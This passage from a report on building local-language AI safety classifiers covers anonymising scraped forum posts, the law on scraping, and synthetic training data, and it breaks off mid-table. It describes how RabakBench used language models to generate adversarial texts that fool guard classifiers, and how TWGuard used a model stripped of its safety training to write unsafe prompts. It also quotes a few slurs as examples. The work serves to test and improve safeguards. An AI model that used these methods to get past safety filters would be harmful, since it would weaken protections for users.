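| Safeguard | Protects against | Leaves exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Searches for exact wording | Distinctive facts about people | Can lose slang and tone |
| Breaking links between posts | Profiles built from several posts | Posts that a search can find | No per-author limits or counts |
| Releasing only post IDs | New copies of deleted text | Every post still online | Dataset shrinks over time |
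| Gated access | Mass downloading | Text seen by approved users | Fewer people can check the data |
| Honouring deletions | Further use of withdrawn posts | Copies others already hold | Repeated checks |
| Releasing a model without its data | Reading the training text | Little, for a small classifier | Outsiders cannot check the labels |

Paraphrasing works badly for safety data because the developer often needs the original wording. Reagle and Gaur (2022), in *Spinning words as disguise*, tried two commercial rewording services on ten Reddit quotations. The services turned "Your parents are toxic" into "Your moms and dads are hazardous", and for another quotation, Google still found the original post from both reworded versions. Reagle and Gaur recommend replacing unusual words, rearranging the sentence and then searching for the result to check that the original doesn't come up. In a safety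 dataset, however, the unusual words are often local slang. Replacing "ceca" with "Indian national" would hide the post better but also remove the slur.

Those services are old, but newer tools can make subtler mistakes. *Reassurance Robots* (2026), a study of posts by people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, used Microsoft's Copilot to reword a post about using ChatGPT to "confess". In that community, confessing is a compulsion. Copilot's version described sharing "really personal confessions", which suggests telling secrets rather than acting on a compulsion, so the paper uses quotations reworded by hand.

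A developer can make a post harder to trace while keeping most of its wording by changing only the phrases that make it easy to find. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) describes a method that indexes every phrase of up to eight words in a collection, then uses a language model to rewrite selected phrases. In one collection of legal documents, each phrase occurred in an average of only 1.27 documents, so a few words are often enough to find the source. On a forum, this method would preserve common slang but might alter a new insult, because its newness makes it rare as well as useful to the developer.

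### Removing the details that identify people

Hiding a post from a search engine does not hide the facts in it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared ways of removing such facts from 53 interviews that an earlier attack had traced to a person or small group. Three AI models with web search then tried to identify the speakers again. The researchers also measured how much information about the speakers and their views remained.

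| Method | Still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal of names and other identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Targeted rewriting of identifying passages | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

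The ranges cover the three attacking models and, for targeted rewriting, three versions of the method. Differential privacy makes random changes that put a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about the original. At its strongest setting, it protected everyone but left nothing useful. Targeted rewriting was the best compromise between privacy and usefulness, though it offers no mathematical guarantee. These interviews were chosen because they were identifiable, so the counts would be much lower for ordinary forum comments.

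The information the researchers measured also differs from what a safety dataset needs. A rewritten comment could keep every fact about its writer's opinions but lose the insult, or the reverse. Replacing personal details may therefore suit safety data better than rewording whole comments, since changing the writer's job from nurse to teacher, for example, usually leaves a comment just as hateful.

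Wen and Li tested replacing identifying details with false ones in artificial interviews based on real people's public information. In a sample of 143 interviews whose speakers at least one system had identified, the systems identified the speaker 75% of the time on average. Masking names reduced this to 62%, and 85% of the speakers were still identified by at least one system. False details reduced the average to 34%. Some models flagged the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors. A developer who used this method on Singaporean posts would have to leave some place names unchanged, because replacing "bedok reservoir" could remove the only sign that a post is about suicide.

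Protection that works now may fail later. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the same sample when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Telling the models to respect privacy reduced the average success rate to 22%, but an attacker can leave out that instruction. A developer can improve the anonymisation of a private dataset as attacks improve, but can't take back text that others have downloaded.

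### Links, post IDs and deletions

Breaking the links between posts means removing usernames and author codes, and usually exact times and thread names. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) notes that community memberships and commenting patterns can identify someone even without the usual identifiers. But researchers use the removed details to cap the number of posts per author, keep the same thread from appearing in both training and test data, and measure how slang changes over time. The developer can do this work privately before release and publish only the finished split, with years instead of exact dates.

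Publishing post IDs instead of text mainly protects writers who later delete their posts. While a post is online, its ID leads directly to it and to the writer's account. If the developer publishes a "self-harm" label beside each ID, anyone can use the file to find vulnerable people. A paraphrase without an ID would protect those writers better.

Honouring deletions can conflict with removing the links between the dataset and the original posts. The developer needs the post IDs to check which posts have disappeared, so somebody has to keep a private file matching each text to its original. That file needs better protection than the dataset. The developer can remove deleted posts from future versions, but people who downloaded an earlier version may keep them.

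Gated access gives the developer some control over who has the text. Users must apply and agree to conditions, and they can lose access, but an approved user could still leak a copy. A stricter option is to let outsiders run tests without downloading the data. Wen and Li have withheld their interviews and are designing a service of this kind. For a safety dataset, a researcher could submit a classifier and get back its scores on hidden posts. The service would need to return totals instead of individual texts, and someone would have to pay to keep it running.

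### LionGuard 2's compromise

*LionGuard 2* released its classifier but withheld its full training data, citing users' privacy and copyright. It instead published about 2,100 synthetic texts, which GPT-4o mini produced by rewriting forum comments as chatbot requests.

Releasing this model carries little risk for the writers. It has about 850,000 parameters and returns only scores, so it can't reproduce a comment as a chatbot might. Someone who already had a comment might be able to test whether it was in the training data, but would learn little else.

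The synthetic texts still need care because each one started as a real person's comment. The published prompt included instructions to keep the original tone, style, topic and intent, but none to remove names or personal details. Turning a statement into a question probably prevents most exact searches from finding the original comment. The team could check this by searching for a few hundred of the rewritten texts, as the more careful Reddit researchers did with their quotations.

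The team added posts about self-harm from a Reddit collection that was already public, so keeping its own copy private could not undo the first release for the people who wrote them.

Outsiders can test the released model for bias and missed harm, but if it fails, they can't tell whether the cause was a wrong label, too few examples or the embedding model. They also can't count how many comments came from the same person or how many their writers have since deleted. The public rewrites are a poor substitute for a sample of the original data because they make up only 8% of the training texts and are written in a different style from the forum comments.

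The team could recover some of this scrutiny without publishing the comments. An independent auditor could read a random sample of 400 comments on the agency's computers and publish only the totals. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the auditor's estimate would usually be within about two percentage points of the true rate. The team could also publish the number of comments per writer and the share of comments that have since disappeared from the forums, if it had kept the private records needed to count them.

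## Is scraping lawful, and do a site's terms bind the scraper?

Scraping a public forum is often lawful, but it depends on who copies the posts, in which country and how. A site's terms generally bind people who have agreed to them, but EU law overrides terms that stop research organisations from mining text, and Singaporean law does the same for anyone who copies works for computer analysis. In the United States, courts disagree about how far a site can use its terms to control the copying of public posts.

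### Five layers of law

At least five kinds of law can apply to the same copied post. Permission under one doesn't count as permission under another, so a developer with a good copyright defence can still break a contract or a privacy law.

| Layer | What it restricts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying the original wording of a post | Usually the person who wrote it |
| Database right (EU only) | Extracting a substantial part of a collection | The company that invested in the collection |
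| Contract | Whatever the site's terms forbid | The site, against people who accepted the terms |
| Anti-circumvention law | Bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted works | Copyright owners and, in the US, anyone the bypassing injures |
| Data protection | Collecting and using information about identifiable people | Regulators and the people concerned |

Users usually own the copyright in their posts, while a site such as Reddit has only a non-exclusive licence to use them. In the United States, the holder of such a licence cannot sue for infringement. Users can sue, but they must first register the copyright if the work is American, and hardly anyone registers a forum comment. Platforms therefore rely on other legal grounds. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the attorney Vivek Jayaram says Reddit wants to avoid a pure copyright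 fight because such claims are harder to prove.

Copyright doesn't protect a reply such as "same here", which is too short and ordinary, but the threshold is low. Oh and colleagues note that the EU's highest court has held that even an eleven-word extract, shorter than many forum comments, can qualify if it shows the author's own creative choices.

The EU's database right protects a collection if its maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting its contents. Oh and colleagues list it as a possible obstacle to scraping social media. It is less of an obstacle to scraping Reddit than they suggest, because the Database Directive reserves the right for makers based in the EU and Reddit is an American company. An Austrian newspaper such as Der Standard would have a better claim to the right for its comment section.

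### Mining exceptions and the GDPR in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. The first, Article 3, lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they can lawfully access, including those freely available online, to mine them for scientific research. Article 7 makes any contract term that conflicts with this exception unenforceable. A university can therefore mine a public forum whose terms forbid scraping, though the forum doesn't have to supply data or keep its pages open.

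Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, but rightholders can opt out. For online content, the opt-out has to be machine-readable, such as through robots.txt. Article 7 doesn't protect this second exception, so a contract can also restrict it.

The opt-out is harder to interpret on forums, because the site writes the robots.txt file but the users own the posts. A company could argue that the file does not reserve the users' rights, and a forum could answer that its licence from users lets it act for them. Relying on the company's argument would be risky, especially if the forum's terms also forbid mining.

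Oh and colleagues consider it unclear whether either exception covers training AI models. The directive defines mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations, which describes a safety classifier's training fairly well. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to respect Article 4 opt-outs, which would make little sense if the exception never applied to training. The exceptions permit copying and extracting posts but not publishing them.

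The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies separately from copyright. Posts are personal data if someone could identify the writer, even if the posts are public. Collecting posts, storing usernames, training a model and publishing results all count as processing.

Oh and colleagues built their compliance framework, PETLP, around these duties. It adds a presentation stage, for publishing the results, to the usual stages of a data project (extracting, transforming and loading). Before collecting anything, a project team writes a data protection impact assessment, which describes the planned processing, why it is necessary, and its risks and safeguards. The team updates the assessment at every stage, so it reconsiders the risks when it decides to add usernames or release a model.

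The framework also requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Public authorities and universities with a statutory research mandate can usually rely on a task in the public interest. Companies normally rely on their legitimate interests and must record why these outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Neither basis requires the writers' consent, which is only one of several possible legal bases.

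Necessity is harder to show. According to Oh and colleagues, researchers cannot scrape whole Reddit communities in case some posts prove useful. LionGuard's developers labelled less than 2% of the comments they collected. A European team with the same design could argue that it needed the full collection to find rare harmful posts and draw a random sample from the rest. That seems a reasonable justification for collecting the comments, but a weaker one for keeping the unlabelled comments after sampling.

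Safety datasets also contain a lot of information that the GDPR gives extra protection, such as details of people's health, religion, ethnic origin and sexuality. There is an exception for information that people have clearly made public about themselves. It would apply to a user's post about his own depression, but not to a post that reveals a neighbour's.

The GDPR applies to an organisation based outside the EU only if the processing relates to offering people in the EU goods or services, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A Singaporean agency that copies a Singaporean forum once probably does neither, even if some of the posters live in Germany. A company that follows the posts of European users for months is much more likely to be monitoring them. Oh and colleagues argue that the regulation applies to any processing of data about people in the EU, wherever the researchers are, but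 that is too broad.

### LionGuard and Singapore's Copyright Act

Foo and Khoo write that Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permitted their collection of publicly available HardwareZone comments. Section 244 allows copying for computational data analysis, which section 243 expressly defines to include using works as examples to improve a computer program. The Act therefore leaves much less doubt than the EU directive about whether it covers training. Companies, government agencies and universities can all use the exception, and rightholders cannot opt out.

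It has several conditions:

- The developer makes the copy for computational analysis, or to prepare the work for it, and uses it for nothing else.
- The developer has lawful access to the original. Somebody who gets around a paywall does not.
- The developer gives copies to others only to verify the results or for collaborative research on the same subject.
- The original is not itself an infringing copy, with exceptions that mainly protect developers who did not know that it was.

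Breaking a database's terms of use can also make access unlawful, but section 187 stops a forum from using its terms to defeat the exception by banning scraping. The section makes a contract term void to the extent that it directly or indirectly excludes or restricts the permitted analysis, and a court has to ignore void terms when it decides whether access was lawful. A ban on copying posts for machine learning would therefore have no effect, but a rule against overloading the forum's servers would probably still apply, because a developer can obey it and still analyse the posts.

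Foo and Khoo's argument is therefore strong for copying the comments and training on them, but less certain for labelling. The team sent the comments to other companies' language models, and crowdworkers read some of the comments. If a court treated this as supplying copies to other people, the team would have to show that it did so for verification or collaborative research. Checking labels with crowdworkers may count as verification, but paying a company to run a labelling model looks more like buying a service. The team could argue that the companies only processed the comments on its behalf.

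The same condition would prevent the team from posting the dataset online for anyone to use, which supports the *LionGuard 2* team's decision to withhold its training data.

HardwareZone's new age check also affects lawful access. Evading the check to collect "mature" posts would be legally much like evading a paywall. The comments in LionGuard's dataset predate the check.

Foo and Khoo name the Pushshift API as their source for the Reddit comments but give no legal basis. The Singaporean exception could cover copying done in Singapore, wherever the commenter lives, if Pushshift's own copies meet the last condition. But a Californian court applying Reddit's user agreement might not follow a Singaporean rule that voids the agreement's terms.

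Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, rather than its Copyright Act, covers personal data. It exempts public agencies such as GovTech, which follow the government's own data rules. Companies and universities must comply with it, but they can collect and use publicly available personal data without consent. Their other duties, such as keeping the data secure, still apply.

### Fair use and contracts in the United States

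The United States has no specific exception for text mining, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence to copyright claims. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Anthropic's language models on copyrighted books was fair use (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models*, 2025). But he let the authors' claims over pirated copies proceed towards trial, so a developer may need to defend how it obtained the text as well as how it used it.

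A safety classifier should have a better case on market effect than a chatbot, since nobody would use it instead of reading a forum. But Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, and releasing the posts would be harder to defend than training on them privately.

Fair use is not a defence to a breach of contract claim. A site that sues over its terms must first show that the scraper agreed to them. People usually have to accept the terms to open an account, but a visitor to a public page may never have seen them. In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled for the data company Bright Data, which Meta had sued, because Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Reddit plans to become mainly logged-in, which will make agreement easier to prove because more of its readers will have accepted its terms.

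The site's claim also has to survive Section 301 of the US Copyright Act, which blocks, or preempts, state-law claims that enforce rights equivalent to copyright. Without this rule, a platform could use its terms to control copying that the Act allows. A claim survives if the site has to prove an extra element that makes the claim different in kind from a complaint about copying. In May 2024, Judge Alsup dismissed a scraping suit by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, partly because he considered X's claims over copied posts preempted.

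### What the court decided in *Reddit v. Anthropic*

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots copied users' posts without authorisation to train its chatbot, Claude. Reddit made no copyright claim. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that Reddit's complaint was really about copying and that the Copyright Act preempted all five of its claims.

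Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to the state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026. She accepted that Reddit's content is the kind of work copyright covers, but found an extra element in every claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a law firm's summary of the order, sets them out:

| Claim | What it involves besides copying |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Terms on how programs may access the site, and a ban on impairing its systems |
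| Unjust enrichment | Bypassing technical safeguards |
| Trespass to chattels (interfering with property, here Reddit's servers) | Bypassing technical safeguards |
| Interference with contract | Reddit's duty to protect its users' privacy |
| Unfair competition | Among other things, telling the public that Anthropic obeyed robots.txt while ignoring it |

These are Reddit's allegations, and the order decided only which court should hear them. Thompson's statement in the order that the two companies are "contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement" rests on the complaint, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Anthropic had not yet had to answer the complaint on the merits when Rijo wrote in late September. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that the agreement lets bots onto the site but forbids scraping,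 though he described the contract as "an allegation of a bargain".

The order is also weak evidence about preemption, because a federal judge has to send a case back if there is any doubt about federal jurisdiction. Anthropic has since asked the state court to dismiss the claims on preemption grounds, and the state judge heard arguments on 12 August. *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reports that he appeared receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but did not indicate how he would rule.

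### When a technical barrier counts as a lock

Reddit's other case concerns posts copied from Google's search results. In a complaint filed in New York in October 2025, Reddit (2025) accused SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, an AI search company, of getting around SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping bots out of its results. SearchGuard relies partly on CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Reddit alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased fortyfold after Reddit told the company to stop.

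The main claims rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technological measure that controls access to copyrighted works. On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of the case to continue. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) gives his decision on each claim:

| Claim | Defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing an access control | SerpApi and Perplexity | Continues |
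| Supplying a tool for bypassing access controls | SerpApi | Continues |
| Supplying a tool for defeating copy protection | SerpApi | Dismissed |
| Civil conspiracy | SerpApi and Perplexity | Continues |
| Unjust enrichment and unfair competition | SerpApi and Perplexity | Dismissed as preempted |

At this stage, the judge had to assume that Reddit's factual allegations were true, so he has not found that either company bypassed anything. He did decide several points of law that affect people who build datasets.

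The defendants argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that anyone can read. Engelmayer rejected this argument, comparing the system to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for visitors. On this view, a forum's pages can be closed to programs even if any person can read them.

SerpApi also argued that snippets in search results are too short to be copyrighted. Engelmayer answered that the rule against protecting short phrases applies to names and slogans of a few words, not excerpts of several sentences.

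Reddit could sue even though it does not own most of the posts, because the statute gives a claim to anyone injured by the bypassing. The injuries Engelmayer accepted include lost licensing income and harm to Reddit's reputation when its deletion feature, which helps people discuss sensitive subjects candidly, is undermined. He also relied on the tens of thousands of posts and comments that Reddit wrote itself. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit has no copyright interest in its users' posts and that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit. He sees such lawsuits as an attempt to charge for access to the open web. Reddit licenses the same posts to Google and OpenAI, so it is protecting its income as well as its users.

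A federal judge in California, however, dismissed a similar lawsuit by Google against SerpApi in July 2026 because, as Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* explains, Google had not plausibly alleged that copyright owners authorised its anti-scraping system. Google may file again. Engelmayer distinguished Reddit's case from Google's because Reddit had described terms in its agreement with Google that restrict Google's use of the posts and require Google to protect them.

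In December 2025, another judge of the same New York court ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that crawling a site in violation of its robots.txt file does not breach the anti-circumvention rules (Sookman, 2025). Unlike a CAPTCHA, the file contains a request to stay out but does not block programs that ignore it. Ignoring robots.txt can still matter to other legal claims, such as Reddit's unfair competition claim against Anthropic.

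Under these US rulings, a developer whose program requests public pages openly and stops when the site blocks it faces much less risk under section 1201 than one who rotates proxies or imitates a human visitor. The statute sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every CAPTCHA separately, the operator of a program that defeated 10,000 of them could owe at least $2 million. Fair use may not help, because courts disagree about whether bypassing a barrier is unlawful when no copyright infringement follows, and Engelmayer did not settle that question.

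The two Reddit rulings conflict on unjust enrichment. Thompson thought that bypassing technical safeguards made this claim different from a copyright claim, but Engelmayer disagreed. Judge Sidney Stein, who decided the Ziff Davis case, also held that copyright law preempted an unjust enrichment claim. Neither federal court binds the other, so a developer in the United States can't yet predict which state-law claims a scraped site could bring.

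### Reddit's rules and the end of open Pushshift access

Reddit's data API terms, as revised in 2023, give developers no right to train a machine learning model on users' posts without the rightsholders' permission. The terms make no exception for safety, so they apply to a classifier that detects suicide threats as well as to a commercial chatbot. Reddit is closing public API access, so a new team would need a written agreement anyway.

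Agreements may also become more detailed. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* suggests that businesses will be in a stronger position to sue if they clearly document partners' access rights, restrictions and authority to use protective technology. A safety team that negotiates with Reddit should therefore check that the agreement covers everything it plans to do, including human labelling, releasing the classifier and keeping a test set after the agreement ends.

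Pushshift no longer gives researchers the access that LionGuard used to collect Reddit comments. Reddit cut off Pushshift's API access in May 2023, saying the archive had broken the API terms, and later restored access only for approved moderators to use in moderation. If LionGuard relied on Pushshift's live collection, its Reddit comments probably stop in spring 2023, while its HardwareZone comments continue until at least September. Old copies of the archive still circulate, but a new team could not repeat the collection with Reddit's approval.

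If a developer gets Reddit posts from an archive and has never accepted Reddit's terms, Reddit may have a contract claim only against the archive. But many developers have Reddit accounts and will have accepted the user agreement when they opened them. The people who wrote the posts also keep their copyright, because an archive can't give away rights it doesn't have, and data-protection law still applies.

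### A university, an agency and a company collect the same forum

Suppose a university, a government agency and a company each want 100,000 comments from one forum to train a hate speech classifier. Anyone can read the forum without an account. Its terms forbid scraping and AI training, and its robots.txt file disallows all crawlers. The table shows each collector's legal position if it and the forum were in the same jurisdiction.

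| Place and layer | University | Government agency | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, copyright | Article 3 permits copying | Article 4, if the opt-out is invalid | Article 4, if the opt-out is invalid |
| EU, contract | Ban on mining unenforceable | Ban binds if accepted | Ban binds if accepted |
| EU, data protection | Public-interest task | Public-interest task, if its legal mandate covers the project | Legitimate interests, with a written assessment |
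| Singapore, copyright and contract | Analysis permitted, contrary terms void | Same | Same |
| Singapore, data protection | Data Protection Act, no consent needed for public data | Government's own rules | Data Protection Act, no consent needed for public data |
| US, copyright | Fair use, stronger if non-commercial | Fair use, stronger if non-commercial | Fair use, judged on its purpose and market effect |
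| US, contract | Depends on acceptance and preemption | Same | Same |

The agency is the hardest case in the EU. Article 3 covers an organisation only if its main purpose is research, or education that includes research, and it works on a non-profit basis or under a state-recognised public-interest mission. A public research institute would qualify. An agency that builds digital services, as GovTech does in Singapore, probably would not, even if the project was good research. It would then have to respect a valid opt-out, as a company would.

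If the forum put its comments behind a login, all three would have to accept its terms to read them. The ban on mining would still be unenforceable against the European university and void in Singapore. In the United States, the forum could then show that each collector had agreed to the ban, though the collector could still argue preemption. If the forum instead used CAPTCHAs to block programs, bypassing them would be risky for all three. Neither the European research exception nor the Singaporean one gives a general right to bypass a technical barrier.

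The company might try to avoid the European opt-out by asking the university to do the scraping. The directive allows universities to work with private partners, but it excludes a research organisation from the research exception if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. Even an independent university could not transfer its exception along with the data. If it sent the 100,000 comments to the company for a commercial product, the company would be making new copies for its own purpose and would need its own legal basis under both copyright law and the GDPR.

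## Can synthetic text replace scraped posts?

Synthetic text, which a model has written, rewritten or translated, can replace some scraped posts, but it works best when a developer has real posts to start from and to test on. Classifiers trained on synthetic text can perform almost as well as those trained on human writing when the abuse is widely known and in a major language. Results are much less reliable for local slang and for languages that models handle poorly.

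### Four methods and the real text behind them

| Method | What the model does | Real text it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Generating from a description | Writes a new text to fit a harm category, target group or character | The human writing it learned from, and any posts behind the description |
| Rewriting | Changes a post's form, for example from a comment to a chatbot request | One real post for each new text |
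| Translating | Puts a labelled text into another language | The original dataset, and the writing from which the model learned the other language |
| Generating variants | Writes new texts close to known examples | A set of real examples |

Researchers were generating hate speech on a large scale by 2022, when Hartvigsen and others published ToxiGen. It contains 274,000 items covering 13 groups, according to Chua and colleagues. Newer projects often combine several methods.

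### Rewriting comments as chatbot requests

LionGuard 2 used GPT-4o mini to rewrite forum comments as chatbot requests, so that its classifier would train on both styles. GPT-4o mini was instructed to keep safe comments safe and to preserve any harm in unsafe ones. In one example from the prompt, "your advice is garbage" becomes "how I scold my colleague for his trash advice?"

The rewritten version still sounds Singaporean, but it is now a request for help insulting someone else, whereas the original comment insulted the person who gave the advice. Because the harm had changed, the original label might no longer apply, so the team had its three labelling models label the rewrites as well.

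The ablations in *LionGuard 2* do not show how much the rewrites improved the classifier. The rewrites make up 8% of the training texts but 53% of the test texts, so the test largely measures how well the classifier handles one model's version of Singlish requests.

About two-thirds of the English texts in LionGuard 2's training data come from WildGuardTrain, a public dataset that is 87% synthetic. If the texts the team selected have the same proportion, the model was trained on about as many generated English texts as rewritten comments.

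### RabakBench: comments, templates and attacks

Chua and colleagues used synthetic text mainly to make their benchmark, RabakBench, harder. Its Singlish texts consist of community content (41%), template rewrites (37%) and adversarial examples (22%). For the adversarial examples, one language model generated Singlish texts, and another analysed the target classifier's verdicts and generated suggestions for causing errors. A human reviewer discarded texts that made no sense or did not fit local usage, and the team kept the remaining texts that a classifier misjudged.

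The models needed help with the slang, and one of the published prompts suggests words to use, including "ceca", "sinkie" and "ahtiong". Whoever wrote the prompt already knew which words mattered, so the models supplied new sentences rather than new slang.

The three labelling models, which LionGuard 2 also used, were chosen by comparing their labels with those of six human annotators on 50 examples. Each model's agreement with the human consensus (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.68 and 0.72. The three models then labelled all 1,341 texts by majority vote. Fifty examples are enough to reject a poor labeller, but too few to show much about how well the models label rare categories such as self-harm.

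The table gives the average F1 of the 13 classifiers across Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and shows which classifiers the team had attacked to find adversarial examples.

| Classifier | Average F1 | Attacked to find examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.823 | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.817 | No |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0.695 | No |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.662 | Yes |
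| Llama Guard 4 | 0.636 | No |
| PolyGuard | 0.516 | No |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.514 | Yes |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.511 | Yes |
| WildGuard | 0.473 | No |
| DuoGuard | 0.450 | No |
| ShieldGemma | 0.317 | No |
| Perspective | 0.284 | No |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.215 | Yes |

The ranking is not entirely fair. The team chose more than a fifth of the texts because they fooled at least one of five systems, including the first LionGuard, which puts those systems at a disadvantage. The gpt-oss model had an advantage because its instructions were RabakBench's own definitions of harm.

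The scores are also a poor measure of false alarms. Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 0.87, higher than any of the 13 averages.

Chua and colleagues present WildGuard's average score of 0.473 as a steep fall from the 0.861 its developers reported on English tests. But WildGuard scored 0.789 on Singlish alone. Its average is low mainly because it scored 0.390 in Malay and 0.023 in Tamil, so language was a much bigger obstacle for this classifier than slang.

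### Why translation failed in one project and passed in another

The LionGuard 2 team tried to fill its gap in Malay and Tamil by having GPT-4o mini translate the Singlish training data. It then measured F1 on the Tamil parts of three benchmarks:

| Training data | RabakBench | *SGHateCheck* | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish only | 0.509 | 0.456 | 0.300 |
| Singlish plus translated Malay and Tamil | 0.231 | 0.365 | 0.231 |
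| Translated Tamil only | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.092 |
| Singlish plus English (final version) | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.715 |

Adding Tamil text made the classifier worse at Tamil on all three tests, while adding English made it better. The RabakBench scores imply that recall fell from 34–38% to about 13%, assuming the classifier's flags were at least as accurate as random ones.

After reading some of the translations, the team suspected that the model had either removed the toxicity or misunderstood the context, which would explain the fall in recall. If an insult is translated as a mild remark but keeps the label "unsafe", the classifier can't tell safe and unsafe Tamil texts apart. It then gives any Tamil text a score close to the overall share of unsafe training texts, which was 13% in the final dataset. Since 0.13 is far below the threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags almost nothing.

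RabakBench used the same model, GPT-4o mini, but with much more human help. Professional translators in Singapore prepared 20 example translations for each language in three rounds. They chose among the outputs of three models or wrote their own, then narrowed these to one version of each. In Malay, only two of the 20 final translations came from a model, mostly because the translators preferred colloquial spellings to standard ones. For each new text, the team put the most similar examples into the prompt, along with an instruction not to soften the tone.

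Native speakers then rated 200 of the machine translations in each language from 1 to 5, along with the 20 human-approved ones:

| Language | Human-approved translations | Machine translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 3.30 | 2.49 | −0.81 |
| Chinese | 4.07 | 3.83 | −0.24 |
| Malay | 4.08 | 4.09 | +0.01 |

The two projects therefore disagree less than they seem to. Translation passed review in Chinese and Malay, but the training experiment's detailed results are for Tamil, where the benchmark's translations were also poor. Even the human-approved Tamil versions scored only 3.30, though just two people rated them. Singlish borrows many words from Hokkien and Malay that have no direct equivalent in Tamil.

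The embedding model may also have contributed to the classifier's poor results on Tamil. On a scale where identical meanings score close to 1, OpenAI's model gave English sentences and their Tamil translations an average similarity of 0.325, compared with 0.749 for Malay. It scored the human-approved Tamil translations at only 0.308, so it may represent even good Tamil badly. The team could separate this cause from poor translation by training the classifier on a few hundred Tamil texts written by native speakers. If it still did badly, better translations would not help.

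In a test, a poor translation can also make the label wrong. Chua and colleagues copied the Singlish labels to all the translations, so a Tamil text that had lost its insult would still be labelled unsafe, and a classifier that correctly classified it as safe would be marked wrong. This probably affects only part of the Tamil test, since Qwen3Guard scored 0.833 on it.

### A fully synthetic pipeline

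Translated text can work well as training data for larger languages. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) converted an English safety dataset into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai with almost no human input. The resulting dataset has 386,661 texts, including the English ones.

A language model separated texts tied to a particular culture from general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house. Another model adapted the cultural texts while they were still in English. For India, it might turn a request for jokes about Jews into one for "Sardar" jokes, which mock Sikhs. Four models voted on whether each adapted text had kept its original safety label, and Google Translate translated the texts that had. The team then translated each text back into English and discarded it if its safety label had changed.

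The table shows the average F1 on multilingual tests as the team added each step.

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Earlier guard model trained on English | 0.642 |
| Translated data | 0.817 |
| With cultural adaptation | 0.828 |
| With generated jailbreak prompts | 0.831 |
| With full quality filtering | 0.842 |

Translation accounts for most of the improvement. Cultural adaptation and the full quality filter each add only about 0.01, so careful filtering is probably not the main reason translation succeeded here and failed for LionGuard 2. Joshi and colleagues started from standard English instead of Singlish, chose languages with plenty of online text, and adapted an entire language model instead of training a small classifier on fixed embeddings.

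They acknowledge that the adapting model sometimes returned a text unchanged or changed it only superficially. They also warn that the pipeline may miss linguistic nuances and harms specific to a culture, because it adapts English texts and uses a fixed list of harm categories. The pipeline can move a familiar kind of joke to a new target, but it has nothing to adapt when a harm has no counterpart in the English data. It would be unlikely to produce a Taiwanese gossip-style question, or a post that uses "bedok reservoir" to refer to suicide.

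Chu and colleagues tested the finished model on their Taiwanese data, where its F1 was lower than TWGuard's even though it had been trained on 37,335 Mandarin texts. The test data came from TWGuard's data pool, which favoured TWGuard. But synthetic data has also done better than forum data on a local test, with the SEA-Guard classifiers, trained on synthetic text about Southeast Asian cultures, beating LionGuard 2 on requests that break the region's taboos.

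### Turning safe prompts into unsafe ones

TWGuard used generated text because it had found few unsafe chatbot prompts. It took the 882 chatbot prompts that annotators had judged safe and asked a model to write three unsafe variants of each. It used a model whose safety training had been removed, because an ordinary one might have refused. People checked all of the roughly 2,650 variants and kept 633 (24%).

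To measure the benefit, the team trained two versions on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. On the test's 133 unsafe and 532 safe texts, their scores correspond to these counts:

| Training data | Training texts | Unsafe texts missed | False alarms | F1 |
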